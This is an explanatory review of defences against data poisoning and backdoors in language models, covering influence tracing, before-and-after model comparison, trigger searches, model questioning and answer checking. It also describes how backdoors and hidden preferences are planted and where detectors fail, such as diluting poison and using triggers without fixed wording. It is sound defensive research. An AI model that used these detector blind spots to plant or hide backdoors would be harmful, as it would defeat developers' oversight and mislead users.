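*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes comparing several datasets that may share a hidden trait. Training on each one changes a model's parameters, and averaging the changes should cancel what is specific to each task and leave the trait's effect. This assumes that the trait changes the parameters in a consistent direction and isn't needed for any of the tasks.

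These methods work best when a developer tests each contributed dataset separately before combining them. If a result is suspicious, the developer can reject that source without identifying which of its examples are poisoned. An attacker could try to avoid detection by diluting the poison with clean examples, but this also weakens attacks that depend on the percentage of poison.

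## Can influence tracing or checks on the trained model catch what data filters miss?

Text that looks harmless can still change a model, so a defender can look for the change rather than for suspicious text. Some methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular answer. Others examine only the finished model.

### Influence functions

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), Koh and Liang adapted an idea from classical statistics to estimate, without retraining a neural network, how it would change if one training example counted slightly more.

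Let ∇L(z) be the gradient of the loss on a training example z, taken at the trained parameters. Let H be the Hessian, a matrix that records how steeply the training loss curves in every direction. Giving z a small extra weight ε moves the parameters by −εH⁻¹∇L(z). The defender also chooses a query q, which is a prompt together with the answer to explain. The loss on the query then changes by about ε times

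I(z, q) = −∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

A negative value means the example makes the answer more probable. With one parameter, a query gradient of 2, a training gradient of 3 and a curvature of 10 give a value of −0.6.

The loss on the attacker's chosen answer usually isn't at a minimum, so it changes in proportion to the amount of poison, whereas the validation loss, which is at a minimum, changes with the square of that amount. Querying the model about the planted behaviour is therefore far more sensitive to poison than routine validation, but the defender must already know what to ask about and, for a backdoor, must include the trigger in the query.

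Influence doesn't depend on whether an example looks wrong. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to predict which patients would return to hospital, using data with only four children, three of whom had returned. When they traced a prediction about another child, each of those four records was 30–40 times as influential as the next most influential record. All four records were accurate, and the skew came from which patients were included in the data.

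Tracing should also work against gradient matching, an attack that distance-based filters could hardly detect. A defender who knew which image the attacker had targeted could directly measure how closely each training example's gradient aligns with the target's.

### What the approximations lose

The Hessian of a model with 8 billion parameters has 64 quintillion entries, too many to compute. EK-FAC, a widely used approximation, replaces it with a simpler matrix that takes little compute to invert. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses EK-FAC to find training examples that promote toxic output in models with billions of parameters. Other methods leave out the Hessian or compress each gradient by random projection, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients.

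These shortcuts reduce accuracy. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, and retrained it 400 times to measure the real effect of changing the training data. They then compared four methods' predictions with the measured effects.

| Method | What it uses | Correlation with the real effect |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of training | 0.98 |
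| SOURCE | A few saved checkpoints | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The finished model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The finished model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC works backwards through the whole training run, so only a developer who controls that run can use it. In another test, Quirke and colleagues removed the 10% of training tokens that MAGIC ranked as most influential for a biosecurity exam. The model's loss on the exam rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed random tokens.

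Even an exact calculation of each example's influence can mislead when poisoned examples are redundant. If 249 poisoned documents plant a backdoor as well as 250 do, removing any one of them changes nothing, although removing all of them would prevent the backdoor. Most methods assume that the effect of removing a group is roughly the sum of the individual effects, which here would be zero. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that redundant or distracting documents make attribution less accurate, and that scoring each token separately and combining only the highest scores improves the results.

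### The largest corpus so far

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) describes what appears to be the largest published influence-tracing run. The run used TrackStar to trace an 8-billion-parameter model's answers to a corpus of 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens, without first narrowing the search. The Olmo 3 pretraining mix has about 37 times as many tokens.

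TrackStar compresses each passage's gradient to 65,536 numbers, which makes 24 trillion for the whole corpus. Computing them takes a pass over all the data, but a developer can store them and reuse them for every later query.

An influence-tracing method can do much worse on a large collection than on a small one. In one test, TRAK, an older method, had to find sentences that support a given fact. Its score was the average of 1/rank for the first correct sentence, so a perfect ranking would score 1. TRAK scored 0.401 when each query came with 300 distracting sentences and 0.001 when the collection held 19.6 million sentences. Chang and colleagues attribute most of this failure to design choices that TrackStar changes.

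A keyword search still beat TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact. TrackStar was better at finding passages that changed the model's answer, which the researchers checked by training on each passage for one extra step. Many of those passages mentioned the same names or the same kind of relation without stating the fact. A defender who knows the trigger or the exact claim should therefore try a keyword search first. Influence tracing is more useful for poisoned passages that don't state their message, though Chang and colleagues searched for sources of facts, not planted documents.

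### Tracing back from a failure

A defender who has seen a model fail can try to trace that failure back to the training data that caused it. *Poison Forensics* (Shan et al., 2022) proposed a method for doing this. The method groups training examples by their effect on the model's parameters, then repeatedly discards groups that the failure doesn't depend on.

Applying influence functions directly to the failure is less reliable. *Delta-Influence* (2024) reports that even advanced versions failed to identify the poisoned examples in deep networks. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports more success on instructions with a single trigger, but accuracy dropped as the number of different triggers grew. Comparing the representations of examples worked better. *IF-GUIDE* cites other studies in which influence functions outperformed such comparisons, so neither approach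 is best for every task.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) combines the two by computing gradients with respect to the model's representations. In a test where 5% of 5,000 fine-tuning examples carried a backdoor, this method ranked the poisoned examples almost perfectly. The area under its precision-recall curve was nearly 100%, compared with about 5% for random guessing. Ordinary gradient methods did poorly. The test set contained 250 poisoned examples, a number that can also be enough to plant a backdoor in pretraining, but they were mixed with thousands of clean examples instead of a billion.

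In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) made influence tracing fast enough to run on a whole fine-tuning collection. Their method omits the Hessian and computes gradients only in the last four blocks of the network. It processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

They tested it on models that had begun giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects after training on insecure code. They compared the gradients of those answers with the gradients of 6,000 insecure programs and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. The insecure programs tended to score higher, with an AUC of 86.5% for a Mistral model and 60.4% for a Qwen model. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with equal variance, catching 95% of the insecure code with the Mistral model would mean flagging about half of the secure code.

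Reddy and colleagues also applied the method to Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset that they hadn't poisoned. They deleted the 20% of examples whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers. This reduced the success rate of an automated attack on the models' safety training by up to 22% and largely preserved their other abilities. A filter based on a model judge did less well. The deleted examples included failed tool calls and arithmetic told as stories, which a content filter would be unlikely to flag. Deleting a fifth of a dataset is a lot of data to lose to remove a few hundred poisoned examples, though it may be acceptable when the aim is a safer model.

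Some gradient methods don't need a query. *GradSentry* (2026) measures how evenly each example's gradient is spread over different directions. In its fine-tuning experiments, the gradients of poisoned examples were more evenly spread than those of clean ones. The paper doesn't test the method on pretraining.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) instead measures each example's average influence on 1,000 clean documents, then checks the meaning of the most influential examples. It targets poison that contains a contradiction, such as a negative summary of a positive article, on the theory that such examples force large changes to the model's parameters. Clean-label poison needn't contain a contradiction, so this method may miss it.

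A high influence score doesn't prove that an example caused the behaviour, whichever method produced the score. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting examples. The direct test is to delete the suspect examples, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears, which is practical for most fine-tuning but not for most pretraining.

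### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

A defender who doesn't know the planted behaviour can look for whatever changed during fine-tuning. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) did this with poison tied to a task, such as poison that makes the model mention Guatemala whenever a user asks for a short verse. The defender needs to query the model from before and after fine-tuning, but doesn't need the weights or the training data.

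The method gives the original and fine-tuned models prompts from 141 kinds of task and measures how much their next-token probabilities differ. It selects the three tasks with the largest differences and samples 90 responses to each from both models. It then looks for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's responses and in none of the original's.

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 108 models on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The attack worked in 53 of them, by the same 60% standard. The method identified the right task for 56 models, including 45 of those 53. It also flagged one of 30 clean models because that model kept writing "make sure". Generating one model's responses took about 2.3 GPU minutes per task.

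More varied fine-tuning made detection harder. With 20 clean tasks in the training data, the method identified the poisoned task for eight of 12 models. With 40 or 100 clean tasks, it did so for at most two. Checking ten tasks instead of three brought the number back to eight. If the poisoned task was missing from the auditor's list, the method passed 100 of the 108 models as clean. It also relies on repeated wording, so it would probably miss an opinion that the model expresses differently each time.

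Comparing weights can take even less compute. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a method that flagged every backdoored model in its experiments, but also two clean ones trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Adjusting for the size of the weight changes removed both false alarms, and the method still caught all 50 suspect models in that test. The test included only six clean models, so the false positive rate could still be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level. The method also needs other clean fine-tuned models for comparison.

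*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found that the results of comparing a model's internal activity with a reference model's depend on the choice of reference and on how researchers trained the model under test. Poison from pretraining is a more basic problem because the model already contains it before fine-tuning, so comparing the versions from before and after fine-tuning could miss the backdoor completely.

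### Predicting what a dataset will teach

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, look for unwanted lessons before training begins. They studied preference data, in which each prompt has a preferred answer and a rejected one. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal representations into simpler features, shows which concepts each answer contains. The method sorts the answer pairs into groups by subject and, for each group and concept, computes

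Δ = (average of u inside the group) − (average of u outside it),

where u measures how much more the concept appears in the preferred answer than in the rejected one. If refusals are 10 percentage points less common in preferred answers about weapons, but 5 points more common in preferred answers elsewhere, Δ is −15 points. Training on such data should make the model less likely to refuse questions about weapons.

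In a test on Dolci, a public preference dataset, predictions for the whole dataset explained 90% of the variation in how concepts changed after training. Predictions for particular kinds of prompt explained 58%. The method also found examples in Dolci that reward compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did score lower on safety. Like the birthday cakes in CC3M, these examples were already in the data.

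The method identifies groups of examples, which a developer can then read or remove. But Bhalla and colleagues found that groups making up about 0.1% of the data often had no noticeable effect on behaviour, which limits prediction for rare prompts. A group of 250 documents in a billion is 4,000 times smaller than that. *Phantom Transfer* suggests this kind of analysis as a defence against its own attack but doesn't test it.

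*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) similarly aims to predict from a dataset whether fine-tuning on it will cause broad misbehaviour. So far it covers datasets of 1,000 examples.

### Searching a finished model for its trigger

Someone who downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data or get a clean copy for comparison. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test what such a defender could do. The models have 1 to 70 billion parameters, and most were trained on data that was 10% poisoned. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests, but doesn't know the trigger.

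In the most successful method, the researchers added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They ranked the candidates by how often each produced the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

That result overstates what a defender could achieve, because the trigger was always on the list and the researchers inserted it where it had appeared in training. The test takes about 3.6 million responses, but trying every pair of tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 would take 375 billion.

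Tokens other than the trigger can also produce the behaviour. In one model that had learned to label harmful messages "safe" when it saw the trigger, 97% of random tokens had the same effect, so the trigger's ranking first meant little. Searches that use gradients to build an effective input never found the real trigger, only jailbreaks, which get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor.

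Hughes and colleagues separated many triggers from jailbreaks using second derivatives, which show how strongly an input affects the model's reliance on the weights that produce refusals. Real triggers tended to weaken this reliance more than jailbreaks did. In a smaller set of experiments that Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, adding this measure recovered 42% of triggers, while two gradient searches recovered none.

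They also argue that a defender has to know the attacker's aim. The instruction "Respond Spanish:" makes a model answer in Spanish, and only the lack of harm distinguishes it from a backdoor trigger, so a search for unspecified triggers would find many harmless ones.

Triggers without fixed wording are harder to search for. One attack made models speak negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up, so there was no inserted token to search for. But a backdoor tied to phrases for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", so a defender is more likely to find it by accident.

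Some poisoned models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, also differed from those of a matching clean model, by up to 10 percentage points. A defender who has only the downloaded model can't make that comparison. The difference might be much smaller at pretraining poison rates, where backdoors have barely changed benchmark scores.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner for models with downloadable weights. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), the paper behind it, the scanner doesn't require prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. Backdoored models tend to memorize poisoned examples, and the scanner gets them to reproduce pieces of that text. A developer could use those pieces to find the poisoned documents. Hughes and colleagues point out that the method assumes one fixed phrase at the start of every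 prompt, so it doesn't cover triggers that vary in position or form.

### Questioning the model

The easiest check is to question the trained model. *Phantom Transfer* tested this on models that had a hidden preference for Ronald Reagan and whose training data had passed every filter. The models answered questions such as "What's your favourite thing?", and GPT-5 judged whether the answers were suspicious. It found them suspicious in 100% of runs on these models and 30% of runs on a clean model.

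If one model in 100 carried such a preference and an auditor ran the test once on each, only about 3% of the alarms would be correct. Repeating the test helps a great deal. If the runs were independent, a clean model would look suspicious in ten runs out of ten only about six times in a million. The auditor still needs a clean model to establish that 30% of runs normally look suspicious, and questions that happen to touch on the planted preference.

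Other audits did worse. Petri, an automated tool that uses one model to question another, could barely tell the steered models from the clean one. Having the model continue an answer that began with words such as "My loyalty is to" gave mixed results. When the preference appeared only after a trigger, both this method and direct questioning worked much less well, because the auditor was unlikely to use the trigger.

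### Checking the answers

A developer can also check the model's answers to users without changing the model. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) compare a model's medical statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relations such as which drug treats which disease. The check needs no information about the attack and works whether the poisoned pages were false or merely one-sided, as long as the resulting answer contradicts the graph.

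The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that adding 0.001% medical misinformation to the training data raised harmful completions by 4.8% and left standard benchmark scores unchanged. The knowledge graph caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Together with the reported F1 score of 85.7%, this implies that about 80% of the flags were correct. That share would fall wherever harmful answers are rarer than in the test.

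Every answer has to be checked against a graph of medical facts for as long as the model is in use, and someone has to keep the graph up to date. This check would also miss a preference for a brand or a security hole in a program, because the graph contains nothing to compare them with.

### The price of finding out late

The approaches differ in what they require and in whether they lead back to the data.

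| Check | What the defender needs beforehand | Can it lead to the documents? |
|---|---|---|
| Influence tracing | Training data, weights and usually an example of the behaviour | Yes, as a ranked list |
| Comparing models before and after | The earlier model, or clean models for reference | Only by searching for the phrase it finds |
| Predicting what data will teach | The dataset and a sparse autoencoder | To groups of examples |
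| Searching for a trigger | Weights and usually the suspected behaviour | Only by searching for the trigger |
| Questioning | A clean model and suitable questions | No |
| Checking answers | A trusted knowledge base | No |

A developer can question the model and, if it shows an odd preference, use that preference as the query for influence tracing. Questioning won't reveal a backdoor unless someone finds the trigger, so these methods are better suited to detecting belief manipulation than the rare-trigger attacks that need the fewest documents.

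A large developer has enough compute for the tracing itself. Computing gradients normally takes about twice as much compute as running the model forwards. Reddy and colleagues' method computes gradients only through the last four blocks, so it would use a little over a third of the compute of one training pass with the same model. They found that switching to a smaller model to save more compute made the results too inaccurate.

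To repair a fine-tuned model, a developer can delete the suspected examples and repeat the run. A pretrained model is harder to repair. Deleting 250 documents from the corpus does not change the model already trained on them, further clean training may weaken a backdoor only slowly, and a full rerun takes as much compute as the original.

Restarting from a saved checkpoint could reduce the compute needed for retraining. If 250 poisoned documents were spread evenly through training, the model would have trained on about 100 of them by the 40% mark, which was too few to install the gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The developer could restart from a checkpoint saved at that point, with the remaining poison removed, and save 40% of the compute. No study here tests such a restart, and it would depend on the developer having found nearly all the remaining poison. Someone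 who only downloaded the model can't restart training this way because they have neither the checkpoints nor the data. If Microsoft's scanner flags a model, the main option is to discard it, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*.
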